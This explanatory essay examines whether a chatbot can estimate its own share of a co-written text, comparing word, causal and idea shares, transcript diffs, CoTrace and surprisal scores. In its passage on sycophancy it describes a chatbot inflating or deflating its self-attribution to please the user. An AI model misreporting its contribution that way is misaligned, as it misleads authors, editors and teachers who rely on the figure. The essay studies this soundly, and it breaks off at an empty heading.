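# How well a language model can estimate its own share of a text

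## What counts as a contribution, and what a chatbot can consult

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini let people converse with such a model, and people use them to draft, reword, cut and check their own prose. The finished text does not show who wrote which words, so some authors ask the chatbot. Its reply is a *self-attribution*, a chatbot's statement of how much of a text it contributed. An author may want the answer only out of curiosity, or may give it to an editor, a teacher or a reader as proof.

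Typically, an author pastes in a draft, has the chatbot edit it, accepts most of the edits and then asks something like "what percentage of this is yours?" In *Who Wrote This?*, Raei describes working out a scholarly argument over one long conversation with Claude, then asking it to estimate how the intellectual contribution was split. Claude attributed 97–98% of it to him. When he disputed one item that Claude had credited to itself, Claude immediately gave up the credit.

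The 2–3% that Raei credits to Claude is hard to interpret. By his own account, Claude supplied articulation, elaboration, connections between ideas and some of the literature, which sounds like a good many of the words. But he wasn't asking about words. He describes the 2–3% as a kind of intellectual pressure that forced him to formulate things more sharply. A word count of what the conversation produced might have given a very different figure, and neither figure would have been wrong, because they measure different things.

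### Percentage of what

A chatbot's share of a text can mean at least three quantities. *Word share* is the fraction of words in the final text that the chatbot introduced. *Causal share* is the fraction of changes to the text that the chatbot initiated, whoever typed the words. *Idea share* is the fraction of the text's claims and arguments that the chatbot supplied. An estimate such as "30%" is neither right nor wrong until the author specifies whether it is a share of the words, the changes, or the claims and arguments.

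A chatbot's share of a text can vary widely depending on what you count. Suppose a final text has ten sentences of 20 words each. The chatbot replaced eight words in each of five sentences and wrote a sixth sentence itself. It supplied 40 replacement words and 20 new ones, which is 60 of the 200 words, or 30%. It changed or wrote six of the ten sentences, or 60%. If each sentence contains one claim and the rewording didn't change the author's claims, the chatbot supplied one claim in ten, or 10% of the content. All three figures are correct, so an author who wants to look independent can quote the 10%, and a suspicious editor can quote the 60%.

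The text in the example doesn't determine the chatbot's causal share, because different requests could have produced the same 200 words. The chatbot made six changes, rewording five sentences and adding one. If the author marked the five sentences as clumsy and asked for an extra sentence with an example, every change happened on the author's initiative and the chatbot's causal share is zero, although its word share is still 30%. If the author typed only "improve this", whoever does the counting must decide whether that request caused all six changes or whether the chatbot chose them itself, in which case its causal share is 100%.

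Even the simpler counts require decisions about what to count. Word share ignores deletions, so a chatbot that cuts a rambling 300-word draft to 200 words and adds nothing has a word share of zero. Idea share assumes that rewording preserves meaning, which is false if even one of the eight replacements changes "may" to "will".

Real collaborations split in the same way. In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, an accounting professor, found that an AI had typed about three quarters of one essay's words while people had caused 87% of the changes. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They had a language model label each action as either shaping the goals of the work or carrying them out. These labels are estimates, though checks by hand on a sample put their accuracy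 above 90%. Users accounted for 75–89% of the shaping, depending on the task, and the models for 96–99% of the carrying out. A chatbot asked for its share of such a conversation could defend "a quarter at most" or "nearly everything", depending on which kind of action it counted.

Kim and colleagues also describe two imaginary students. One types every word of an essay after the AI has proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and has the model type the text. Measured by word share, the first student contributed more than the second, even though the first took the thesis from the AI and the second did the thinking.

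Some influence doesn't fit neatly into any of the three shares. For example, a chatbot asks a clarifying question or produces a draft with a visible gap, and the author responds with a new idea. The idea is the author's, but it might never have occurred to them without the question or the draft. Kim and colleagues call this indirect influence and count it separately from requirements that one party states outright. Because of such influence, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) treats human and AI contributions as difficult to tell apart from the output alone. Raei noticed it in his own case, where Claude's phrasings gave him further ideas, which Claude then developed.

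The way an author gives instructions also affects the count, and a vague request such as "Improve this" may hand over more than the author realises. In simulated sessions where a second model played the user, Kim and colleagues found that the assistant originated 31% of the requirements for the work under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague direction.

People who assign credit seem to care about all of these things. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) gave 155 knowledge workers scenarios in which they wrote a text with either a colleague or an AI system. The scenarios varied the type of contribution, its amount, and who took the initiative, which are close to idea share, word share and causal share. All three affected how much credit participants gave. Participants also gave an AI less credit than a human colleague for the same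 contribution, so an editor could not infer from even a perfectly accurate percentage how much credit readers think is due.

Writers still use a single number to describe their share. One study that includes interviews with professional writers takes its title from such a split, *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024). In AI in Society's *What percentage of my text is AI-generated?* (2024), a blogger responds to the request for a percentage by asking which kind of help the questioner means and listing 101 kinds, from fixing comma splices to articulating the thesis. The choice of what to count is even wider outside plain prose. For audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) introduces an index that counts timing, playback type and voice delivery as well as the words.

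### What the chatbot has in front of it

If the author asks specifically for the word share, how well the chatbot can answer depends on how it produces text. It generates likely text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on everything in its *context window*, the text it can read while it answers. This includes as much of the conversation as still fits. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. At each turn the product feeds the earlier conversation back in with the new message, so a chatbot that seems to remember what it wrote ten minutes ago is rereading it.

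By default, the model can consult only what is in its context window. It has no log of its past outputs to look up. The company's servers may well hold last week's chat, but the model cannot read it unless the product puts it into the window.

Products increasingly put some of it there through a feature called memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps when the feature is on. It does not retain every detail of every conversation or search the history for every response, and temporary chats create no memories. In *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, OpenAI advises users to explicitly save anything they always want ChatGPT to take into account.

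Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two ways Claude can draw on earlier conversations. Its memory saves individual topics as the user chats, such as the user's role, projects, preferences and ongoing work. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations. A search covers either the chats outside projects or those within a single project, and it leaves out incognito chats. It appears on screen as a tool call, a step in which the chatbot uses a piece of software.

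Gemini can also refer to earlier conversations, and 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported that the feature reached free users in February. A user can ask Gemini whether it drew on past chats. Gemini also displays a label when it has used saved information, a related feature, but the label is occasionally wrong, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

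The companies built these features to personalise answers, so they save notes such as that a user is writing an article about pension reform and likes short sentences. Such a note doesn't help the chatbot work out which 60 of 200 words it introduced. Searching past chats is more promising, since it can bring back parts of the *transcript*, the saved text of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. But Claude's search uses retrieval, which means it fetches passages relevant to the query, so an author who wants a count would need to make sure that it had returned both the draft and the edited version in full.

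### Three things an estimate can rest on

If the transcript is in its context window, the chatbot can compare the draft that the author pasted in with the version it returned. The transcript is ordinary evidence, so another reader who has it could check the result. Having both versions does not guarantee that the chatbot compares them carefully.

A chatbot can also base its estimate on style, by judging whether a sentence reads like something it would write. Researchers study this ability with tests of self-recognition. The judgement requires only the final text, but at best it helps to estimate word share, because a sentence in the chatbot's style may express the author's idea and have been written at the author's request.

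The model's remaining option is a plausible guess shaped by the question. A model trained on human writing has presumably seen many sentences in which people divide up credit, so "roughly 20%" is a fluent continuation whether or not anything in the context window supports it. "How much of this did you write for me?" and "this is basically all mine, right?" make different answers likely. The model can always produce such a guess, and the wording is as confident as it would be for a figure based on a comparison, so a reader who sees "about 30%" cannot tell how the model got it.

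*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot asked to estimate its share of a text would give a lower figure to an author who clearly hopes to have done the work alone, or a higher one to a teacher who suspects that the chatbot wrote the text.

*Pushback* is a user's challenge to an answer, with or without a reason or an alternative. "That seems too high" and "the fourth sentence was already in my draft" are both pushback, but only the second gives the chatbot something to check. Raei also pushed back by objecting to the one item that Claude had claimed.

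### The same text in three situations

What a chatbot can consult changes with where the author asks, and the ten-sentence text makes this easy to follow.

If the author asks in the same conversation, straight after the edit, the context window still holds the original sentences, the request and the edited version. The chatbot can then find the 60 introduced words and the wording of the request, on which the causal share depends. Length is rarely an obstacle. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 to a million tokens for chats with its recent models and 200,000, or about 500 pages, for the others. An author who pastes in ten versions of a 2,000-word article and gets ten back has used about 40,000 words, well within even the smallest of these windows. If a conversation approaches the limit and the relevant setting is on, Claude summarises earlier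 messages to make room. The introduced words can't be counted from a summary, but Anthropic says Claude can still refer to the full history, so the count may still be possible if the chatbot goes back to it.

Claude could not see what happened before the same conversation began, so everything in the pasted draft looked like the author's, including any sentence that came from a colleague or from a different chatbot the day before. The origins of ideas were even harder to trace, because Claude could know only what Raei chose to type about them. He had been developing his ideas for years, and had once written one of them into a co-authored publication, but it was lost in an editorial disagreement.

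If the author opens a new conversation, with no memory or search in play, and pastes in only the final text, the chatbot has just those 200 words and the question to work from. Nothing marks off the eight words that it put into each of five sentences from the twelve around them, and the words they replaced are gone. The chatbot can only guess from the style. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that ChatGPT cannot reliably determine whether it wrote a text, that it may make up an answer, and that the answer is not reliable evidence of authorship. In its advice to educators, OpenAI went further and called such responses random, with no basis in fact. Both warnings concern the yes-or-no question of whether ChatGPT wrote something, and estimating a percentage requires more information from the same 200 words. Neither warning distinguishes this situation from one in which the draft and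 the edit are both in the context window, so applying them to every self-attribution would stretch them too far.

In the last situation, the author edits the text in a word processor and later returns to the old conversation to ask about the chatbot's share. Suppose the author has deleted the sentence that the chatbot wrote and restored the original wording in two of the five that it changed. The text now has nine sentences and 180 words, of which 24 are the chatbot's. Its word share has fallen from 30% to about 13%, and its idea share from 10% to zero. The transcript still supports the old figures, so a chatbot that relies on it will describe the earlier version. The author can fix much of this by pasting in the current version, which the chatbot can compare with its own edit. But the chatbot can't tell whether words that match neither the draft nor the edit came from the author, an editor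 or another chatbot.

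## The view that a chatbot can work out its share from the conversation

On this view, a chatbot that still has the drafts and instructions in its context window can work out its share just by comparing texts, which ordinary software has done well for decades. It doesn't need to remember writing anything or to recognise its own style.

The view is most convincing for word share, because the comparison follows fixed rules. Causal share and idea share also depend on the conversation, but someone has to interpret what each request led to.

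### Counting the words that survive

The procedure first puts the versions of the text in order and records who produced each one. It then aligns each version with the one before it, matching the words that appear in both in the same order. A matched word keeps its tag, a new word gets the tag of whoever produced the new version, and a deleted word is no longer counted. Each party's word share is the fraction of words in the final version that carry its tag.

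In the ten-sentence example, 60 of the 200 words have the chatbot's tag right after its edit. When the author deletes the added sentence and restores the original wording in two others, the 16 restored words don't match anything in the chatbot's version, so they get the author's tag. The chatbot's tag then remains on 24 of the 180 words.

Programmers usually leave the alignment to a diff program, which looks for the longest series of words (not necessarily adjacent) that two versions have in common. This method can misattribute text that is deleted and later restored. Suppose the author pastes the chatbot's deleted sentence back in. The previous version doesn't contain those 20 words, so the procedure counts them as the author's and puts the chatbot's share at 24 of 200 words (12%) instead of the correct 44 (22%). Moving a paragraph can cause the same error, because many diff programs treat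 a move as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. A more careful comparison would search all the earlier versions for a passage before crediting it to whoever inserted it.

The procedure also requires each version to have a single author. If someone accepts half of the chatbot's edits, types some changes of their own and saves only the result, that version mixes new words from both. The transcript can help here, since it usually still contains the chatbot's full proposal.

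### Running a program and naming a figure

Many chatbots can write and run a short program during a conversation. If the author asks for a diff, the program goes through every word and gives the same result each time it runs on the same texts. It can also print the tagged words so the author can look for mistakes, such as the pasted-back sentence.

If the author asks only "what percentage is yours?", the chatbot may generate a number without counting, since nothing makes it go through every word or keep a tally. The number could still be close, because the two versions in the context window influence it. A chatbot can also list the changed words sentence by sentence and add them up. It may miscount, but the author can check the list.

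Errors can still occur when the chatbot runs a program. If it retypes a 2,000-word draft into the program, it may drop or alter a sentence. The author can avoid this by uploading the versions as files. If the product displays tool calls, the author can also see whether a program ran.

### Zach's twenty-six versions

Zach made this kind of comparison on a real essay. With Claude's help, he had built a tracker for more than 8,000 public comment letters on a US Securities and Exchange Commission proposal on semiannual reporting, and he then wrote an essay with Claude about building it. They saved a numbered copy each time one passed the text to the other. They ended up with 26 versions after the rough draft, a log of every handoff and the full text of their conversation.

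Zach gave Claude the topic, the angles he wanted and rules about his style, and Claude wrote the first draft from the project's records. Zach revised mostly by dictation. He put instructions for Claude in capital letters at the relevant spots in the draft, so the saved copies preserved them along with the text.

Claude's first draft accounted for 24% of the final text by word count, Claude's later passes for 48%, Zach's own edits for 26% and an outside editor for 2%. The later passes contributed about 1,700 words, which implies a total of roughly 3,500. About 41% of the first draft survived. Zach's capitalised instructions came to about 300 words.

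Zach thinks the word count is defensible but misleading. One passage in the essay pairs two accounting scholars who had filed opposing letters. Claude found the letters and wrote every word of the passage, but it did so because Zach had named both scholars in an instruction. He and Claude therefore also counted who caused each substantive change. They sorted the changes into those Zach directed and Claude carried out, defects Zach flagged and Claude fixed, edits Zach made himself, and changes Claude initiated.

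They counted 83 changes and attributed 87% of them to people, including 84% to Zach. Claude initiated the other eleven. According to Zach, all eleven were verification, retrieval or upkeep, such as correcting a premise or holding back an out-of-date graphic, and Claude never added an idea or an argument on its own.

Anyone with the saved versions could repeat the word count. The count of causes is harder to check because it depends on judgement and the judges weren't independent. Zach explains in a footnote that "we" means Claude and himself, so the two main collaborators also divided the credit. He doesn't mention anyone outside the collaboration repeating the count of causes.

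Zach's own examples show how hard some of those judgements must have been. In an early revision, he remarked that Claude was extraordinarily good at spotting duplicate letters, and Claude turned the remark into an anecdote without being asked. Zach later prompted it to look for a real case, and it found two near-identical letters filed on the same day. One coder could attribute the anecdote to Zach's enthusiasm, and another to Claude's initiative. In another case, Zach noticed that some letters didn't mention the job titles that the essay gave their writers. Claude fixed the example and then, without a request, checked everyone else whose credentials the essay cited and replaced two more. Zach describes a third passage, on a statistic for agreement between raters, as "human-initiated, AI-surfaced, AI-drafted, and human-positioned", and a code for who caused the change records only part of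 that description.

A few disputed cases wouldn't overturn the result. If an outside coder reassigned five changes from the human to Claude, the human share would fall from 87% to 81%. The choice of unit could matter more, because each change counts once, whether it adds a section or corrects a number. A coder who split large changes into parts could get a different percentage from the same versions.

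Zach also ran the finished essay through two AI detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. GPTZero classified it as a likely mix of AI and human writing. Pangram put the AI content at 18%, although the version count had attributed 72% of the words to Claude. He warns that one document can't establish how accurate either detector is. Still, the gap suggests that comparing versions can add a lot to what the final text shows.

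### Tracing goals through a conversation

Zach and Claude coded 83 changes for one essay, which would be a lot of work to repeat for every text. Kim and colleagues automated a similar analysis with a tool called CoTrace and ran it on their 638 conversation logs. CoTrace's basic unit is a requirement, the smallest condition that the finished work either meets or doesn't. For example, a requirement might be that a travel plan must include a rest stop after lunch.

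CoTrace uses an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human rater. The judge first splits the conversation into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and labels each as shaping the work or carrying it out. It then extracts the requirements and records which actions created, revised or deleted each one. Next it looks for other actions that influenced a requirement and scores them from 1 to 5. An action that deals with the requirement explicitly gets 4 or 5, and one that only supplies helpful context gets 1 to 3. Finally, CoTrace adds up the scores:

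M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here M is the contribution of party p, in role ρ (shaping or carrying out), to requirement r. The sum runs over all actions a that p performed in that role, and I(a → r) is each action's influence score.

Suppose the chatbot remarks that readers tend to skim long texts, and the author then asks for no more than 200 words. If both actions count as shaping, and the judge gives the remark 2 points and the request 5, the author's share of shaping that requirement is 71% and the chatbot's is 29%. These shares depend on the scoring scale as well as on the conversation. If the scale allowed only 1 point for such a remark, the chatbot's share would be 17%.

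A chatbot's share also depends on the level of detail at which it is measured. Models rarely set the overall goal, but they introduced about 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing and 47% in data analysis. An author may therefore have decided the purpose of a text while the chatbot decided many of the details.

One of the researchers checked a sample of the judge's output from 37 conversations by hand and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These figures are encouraging, but they measure only how many of the extracted items were right, so they wouldn't fall if the judge missed a requirement altogether.

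Kim and colleagues also tested how mistakes by the judge would affect the totals. When they corrupted 30% of its labels at random, the models' share of the shaping moved by only 0.7 percentage points and their share of the carrying out by 5. But random errors can partly cancel out, while a judge that consistently favours one party would shift the total. A comparison of judges found a large difference of this kind, with GPT-5.2, the main judge, tracing 37% of requirements to something the assistant had said and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, tracing 77%.

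Larger models came closer to GPT-5.2. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet took over only the scoring of influence, its results for the users' share of the shaping had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's (1 would mean that both judges ranked the conversations identically). That is reasonable agreement, but the two could still give different percentages for the same conversation.

The people in a conversation may not be reliable judges either. Ten participants planned a trip with a chatbot, rated their own contribution and then looked at CoTrace's analysis. Afterwards they rated their share of carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues point out that seeing the numbers may have swayed them. One participant objected that the analysis gave them no credit for choosing among the chatbot's options. Weighing up options may leave only a short line such as "I'll take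 the second one" in the transcript.

Two graduate students also used the tool to review coursework. They found broadly similar patterns of AI use but disagreed on a student's grade. One gave a zero, and the other kept the original mark of 100.

### Tracing ideas to the author's notes

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, come closer to measuring idea share. They collected 12,660 reviews of 4,057 papers by scientists, choosing reviews from before 2022 so that AI was unlikely to have helped. They had GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek produce new reviews with different amounts of human input. In one condition, the model paraphrased a human review. In another, it received the paper and three to five weaknesses copied word for word from the human review, and expanded them into a full review. In a third, it received only the paper.

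For the paraphrased and expanded reviews, GPT-4o then compared each AI-written sentence with the human material behind it. It labelled the insight human if the sentence's whole point followed from that material, hybrid if part of it did, and AI if none did.

| What the model received | Human insight | Hybrid | AI insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full human review to paraphrase | 82–91% | 2–7% | 6–9% |
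| The paper and a few human criticisms to expand | 7–27% | 69–86% | 3–5% |

The ranges cover the three models that wrote the reviews. In either condition, a diff might show that most of the wording came from the model, but the labels distinguish a model that rephrased a reviewer's criticisms from one that developed them.

GPT-4o labelled 8–14% of the sentences in the paraphrased reviews as hybrid or AI, although a faithful paraphrase shouldn't add any ideas. Either the paraphrasing models added something new, or GPT-4o failed to connect those sentences to the original. Zou and colleagues don't report a human check of these labels, so we can't tell from the percentages which happened.

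The labelling rule also counts an idea as a person's own if it follows from their notes. Suppose a reviewer notes that the experiments used a single dataset, and the chatbot writes that the results may not hold for other data. GPT-4o could reasonably label that insight human, even if the reviewer never drew that conclusion. This version of idea share may therefore overstate the contribution of an author with good notes.

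Zou and colleagues also tested how well models do without the human material. They gave GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model some labelled examples and asked them to sort sentences by where the idea came from. The models scored between 40 and 66 out of 100. A detector that the researchers trained for the task, which could read the paper and the neighbouring sentences, scored above 92 on the original test sentences. The detector's score fell to 66–68 after GPT-4o rewrote the AI-written sentences to remove clues in their style and rhetoric.

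The detector also did poorly on mixed passages. In one test it scored about 96 when the sentences around the target had the same kind of origin, and about 53 when they didn't. A text edited by both an author and a chatbot could easily have many mixed passages, so access to the notes is especially useful for such a text. GPT-4o supplied many of the labels that counted as correct, so all these scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

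### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied a similar approach to a whole company, reporting how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at that level, up from less than 1% in February.

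The definition makes the figure easier to interpret than a bare percentage, but Claude can "lead" without having a high causal share. If a researcher types one broad request and Claude does the rest, Claude leads under Anthropic's definition, even though the researcher may have caused the work according to Zach's method.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so models helped to assess their own part in joint work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Outsiders would find the ratings hard to repeat because the evidence is in internal records. The research organisation METR faced a similar limit when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration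 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Some labels are easier to check. In a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify sessions from their transcripts and compared the results with automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes in the logs. This is good evidence that the model could tell what kind of work was being done, but a log of changed lines can't show whose idea the changes were.

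### Keeping track of who said what

In the hand check of CoTrace, the judge credited the wrong party in six of the nine wrong influence labels, even though a chat transcript marks who wrote each message. In some of these cases, the user had set a broad goal and the assistant had derived a specific requirement from it, but the judge gave the user the main credit for shaping the requirement. Across all three kinds of item checked, 8 of the 28 errors were about who had contributed something.

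The sample is small, but the mistake is easy to understand, because people in a conversation constantly take up each other's points. If a chatbot suggests an example about older savers and the author replies "yes, put the older savers first", a reader who goes by the latest clear instruction will credit the author with the example as well as its position.

CoTrace's accuracy may not carry over to a chatbot's quick answer at the end of a long chat. The conversations in Kim and colleagues' cost breakdown had between 10 and 60 messages, and the judge worked through them in blocks of four turns, with separate steps for requirements and influence. A chatbot that gives one overall figure after 200 messages has more to tell apart and may not go through the conversation systematically. An author can make this easier by asking it to list the changes request by request, with the message in which each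 one first came up.

Human readers have trouble with long logs too. The two students who reviewed coursework said reading the raw conversations took a long time or made them focus mainly on the beginning.

### When part of the history is missing

Even a perfect reader can get the share very wrong if the conversation is incomplete. Suppose the author's original 180-word draft has dropped out of the context window, and the earliest text still there is the chatbot's 200-word edit. A comparison that credits the earliest surviving version to whoever sent it would put the chatbot's share at 100% instead of 30%. If the author had pasted the edited text back into the chat and only that message survived, the same comparison would put the chatbot's share at zero.

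Text that the author pasted in from another chatbot gets the wrong tag in the same way. The transcript shows who sent the words, but that doesn't prove who wrote them.

A chatbot can handle edits made outside the chat more easily if it leaves words of unknown origin unassigned. Suppose the author comes back with a 200-word text in which 50 words match the chatbot's edit, 120 match the author's draft and 30 match neither. The author may have typed those 30 words or taken them from a different conversation with the same chatbot. The chatbot's share of the words is therefore between 25% and 40%, if the other 170 words are attributed correctly. A chatbot that answers "25%" assumes, without saying so, that it wrote none of the 30 unknown words.

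A missing message can matter more to an estimate of causal share than a missing draft. If a transcript is missing the instruction "add an example about older savers" but still contains the example, the example looks like the chatbot's own idea. Zach would have removed much of the evidence for his 87% if he had deleted his capitalised instructions and kept only clean copies of the text.

### Reading rather than self-knowledge

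None of the successful comparisons required the chatbot that wrote the text. GPT-5.2 analysed conversations people had with GPT-4, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. GPT-4o labelled sentences by Gemini and DeepSeek as well as its own, and its instructions didn't identify the model that wrote any of them. A person could also count the words using the drafts and a diff program.

When a chatbot correctly works out its share from the conversation, it shows that it can read the conversation, not that it has any special knowledge of its own contribution. One way to test for such knowledge would be to swap the names in the transcript, so that the author's messages appear to be the chatbot's and vice versa. A chatbot that relied only on the transcript would swap the shares as well. To notice anything wrong, it would need some other clue, such as the style of the sentences.

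An author who wants an accurate figure can give the versions and the conversation to a different model, or run the diff themselves, and see whether the results agree. The chatbot that took part has no better evidence, and its answer may be biased toward what the author wants to hear. A second estimate can reveal a miscounted sentence or a misattributed idea, but if both estimates are based on the same incomplete transcript, they can agree exactly and still be wrong.

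## The view that only a record of the writing process can show who contributed what

A transcript shows who sent a draft but not who wrote it. On this view, even careful reading can't show who wrote it, and finding out who contributed what requires a *process record*, which is dated evidence of how a text was made, such as drafts, an edit history, a keystroke log or transcripts.

The most detailed argument for the view criticises a score that tries to calculate a person's contribution from their prompt and the finished text.

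### Scoring a contribution by surprise

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, reason that a person has contributed a lot to a text if their input makes the text easy to predict. They measure this with *surprisal*, which is how improbable a model finds a piece of text, expressed as the negative logarithm of its probability. A word that the model expects has low surprisal, and a word that it hardly ever expects has high surprisal. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum over its tokens. Human contribution is then

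φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

Here y is the finished text and x is the person's input. I(y) is the surprisal of the text for a model that hasn't been given the input, and I(y | x) is its surprisal for a model that has.

If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the prompt accounts for 60 units and the score is 0.6. If an author pastes in a complete draft and the chatbot only corrects the commas, nearly all the surprisal disappears and the score is close to 1. If the author types "write a poem about spring", most of the poem remains as surprising as before and the score is low.

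Xie and colleagues tested the score on 2,000 texts in each of four genres (news, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts). They had models produce new versions from less and less human material: a full text to polish, a summary, a title and, except for poems, only a subject. The scores fell at each step.

The researchers also had people judge which text in each of 1,500 pairs had more human contribution. The people agreed with the score on 95.93% of the pairs, but the researchers had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The test shows that the score can tell a polished draft from a text generated from a title. It is much weaker evidence about close cases, and it can't show that a score of 0.6 means 60% human contribution, because people judged only which text ranked higher.

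In one real ChatGPT conversation, a user pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person, which scored 0.929. In another, a user asked for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse, which scored only 0.161, although the idea for the animal was in the request. The first score would have been the same if the user had got the story from a different chatbot, because it counts the story as the user's own.

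When nobody has the prompt, Xie and colleagues estimate the least that a person must have supplied. They assume an adequate prompt would lower the text's surprisal to a fixed level per token, which they set separately for each model. The more surprising the text is per token, the higher this version's estimate of the human contribution. Its estimates matched people's judgments on 92.87% of the same pairs. Xie and colleagues caution that neither version measures creativity or originality.

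### Eight meaningless codes

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to raise the score for the person's contribution. They added random strings such as "PX-7A9-A11" to a prompt and asked the model to copy them into its news article. The strings have no bearing on the story, but the formula credits them to the person because the prompt raises the model's probability of producing them from almost zero to almost one.

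With Llama-3.1-8B, articles written from a title alone averaged 0.55, and those written from a title and eight meaningless codes averaged 0.75. On a smaller set of 30 articles, adding the codes raised scores by 0.20, while giving the model a summary instead of a title raised them by 0.17. By this measure, a person who supplied a title and the codes contributed more than one who supplied the article's key ideas.

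The articles with and without codes were different texts, so Amin and colleagues also ran a test in which only the context changed. They added a line of codes to a finished article and scored it three times, giving the scoring model first a prompt with the same codes, then the prompt without codes, and then one with different codes of the same type.

Llama-3.1-8B scored the unchanged text at 0.68 with the matching codes in the prompt and 0.17 without them. Across seven models and 300 news items, adding the matching codes raised the score in every case, by an average of 32 to 51 points depending on the model. Different codes of the same type also raised the score because they made the format predictable, but it was still 16 to 29 points higher with the matching codes. Results were similar when three of the models scored 200 scientific abstracts.

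The differences were larger when the models worked the codes into the articles themselves. Articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.85 when the scoring model read the full prompt and 0.15 when it read only the request without the codes. A company that runs a chatbot may have the full prompt on its servers, while a teacher may see only the part that a student chooses to show, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same article with the same formula.

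The version that needs no prompt also fails. Adding eight codes raised Llama-3.1-8B's average estimate of the minimum human contribution from 0.36 to 0.68, simply because the codes were improbable.

### Why rare strings count for so much

The score is an average over the parts of a text, weighted by surprisal. Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with 400 units of surprisal, of which the prompt explains 40%, followed by codes with another 100 units, of which it explains 95%. The article has 80% of the total surprisal and the codes have 20%, so the score is

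0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The totals give the same result, since the prompt explains 160 units of the article's surprisal and 95 of the codes', or 255 out of 500. Adding the codes raises the score from 0.40 to 0.51 without changing the article. A few codes are enough because random characters often have several units of surprisal per token, while fluent model-written prose has about one. In the Llama test, eight short strings together had about half as much surprisal as a 200-word article.

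By the same arithmetic, codes pull the total towards their own score, so the trick works best when the rest of the text scores low. A line of matching codes raised the scores of articles that Llama had written from a title or subject by 14 points, but did not raise the score of a polished human draft.

Amin and colleagues accept the objection that the codes are information the person supplied, and point out that a sample number may be exactly what matters in a laboratory protocol. But someone still has to decide which information matters for the text in question, because the formula can't measure that.

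The attack also has practical limits, since random codes stand out in a news article and subtler tricks, such as requiring rare words, had little or no effect in pilot tests. Most authors would never try it. But names, quotations and technical terms can also be hard to guess and easy to copy, so an honest author may get more credit for pasting in a supplier's address than for a short, decisive argument. Ignoring all such strings would remove real measurements as well as meaningless codes.

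### Two histories behind one transcript

A better formula might solve the problem with the codes, but Amin and colleagues' second argument applies to every method that relies on the transcript, including a chatbot's reading of its own conversation.

A transcript containing a detailed prompt and a polished essay could have more than one history. The person may have worked out the essay's claims and written the prompt, or a different model may have done both and the person pasted in the result. In the second case, the person's contribution is zero.

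Since the transcript is the same, any method must give the same estimate, e, for both histories. The error is the distance between e and c in the first history and between e and zero in the second. These two distances add up to at least c, so one of them is at least c/2. If c is 0.8, an estimate of 0.8 is exactly right for the first history and wrong by 0.8 for the second. An estimate of 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 for both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

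If a transcript is compatible with any contribution between a low and a high value, an estimate can be wrong by at least half the distance between them. The larger the person's share seems from the transcript, the larger the possible error. A more capable model doesn't help, because it can learn only which writing history is more common, and the transcript doesn't show which one took place. The problem arises even when people are honest, since they also paste in templates and passages they have looked up.

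In the ten-sentence example, the chatbot can correctly report that it introduced 60 of the 200 words during the conversation, wherever the other 140 came from. But it may be wrong if it then tells the author that "the other 70% is yours". That is correct if the author wrote the draft, but if the draft came from another chatbot, the author's share of the words is zero, so any single estimate of that share is off by at least 35 percentage points in one of the two cases. For ideas, the minimum error is 45 points, because the draft supplied nine of the ten claims. The limit therefore mainly affects estimates of the author's share, which is usually what an author wants to prove.

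Asking the user where the draft came from doesn't remove the limit. The reply becomes part of the transcript, and someone who copied the draft can also type "I wrote it myself". A search of past chats might find an earlier session with the same chatbot, but normally not one with a competitor's product. The chatbot can still be accurate if it makes its answer conditional, for example by saying that 70% of the words are the user's if the user wrote the draft.

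### The worst case and the usual case

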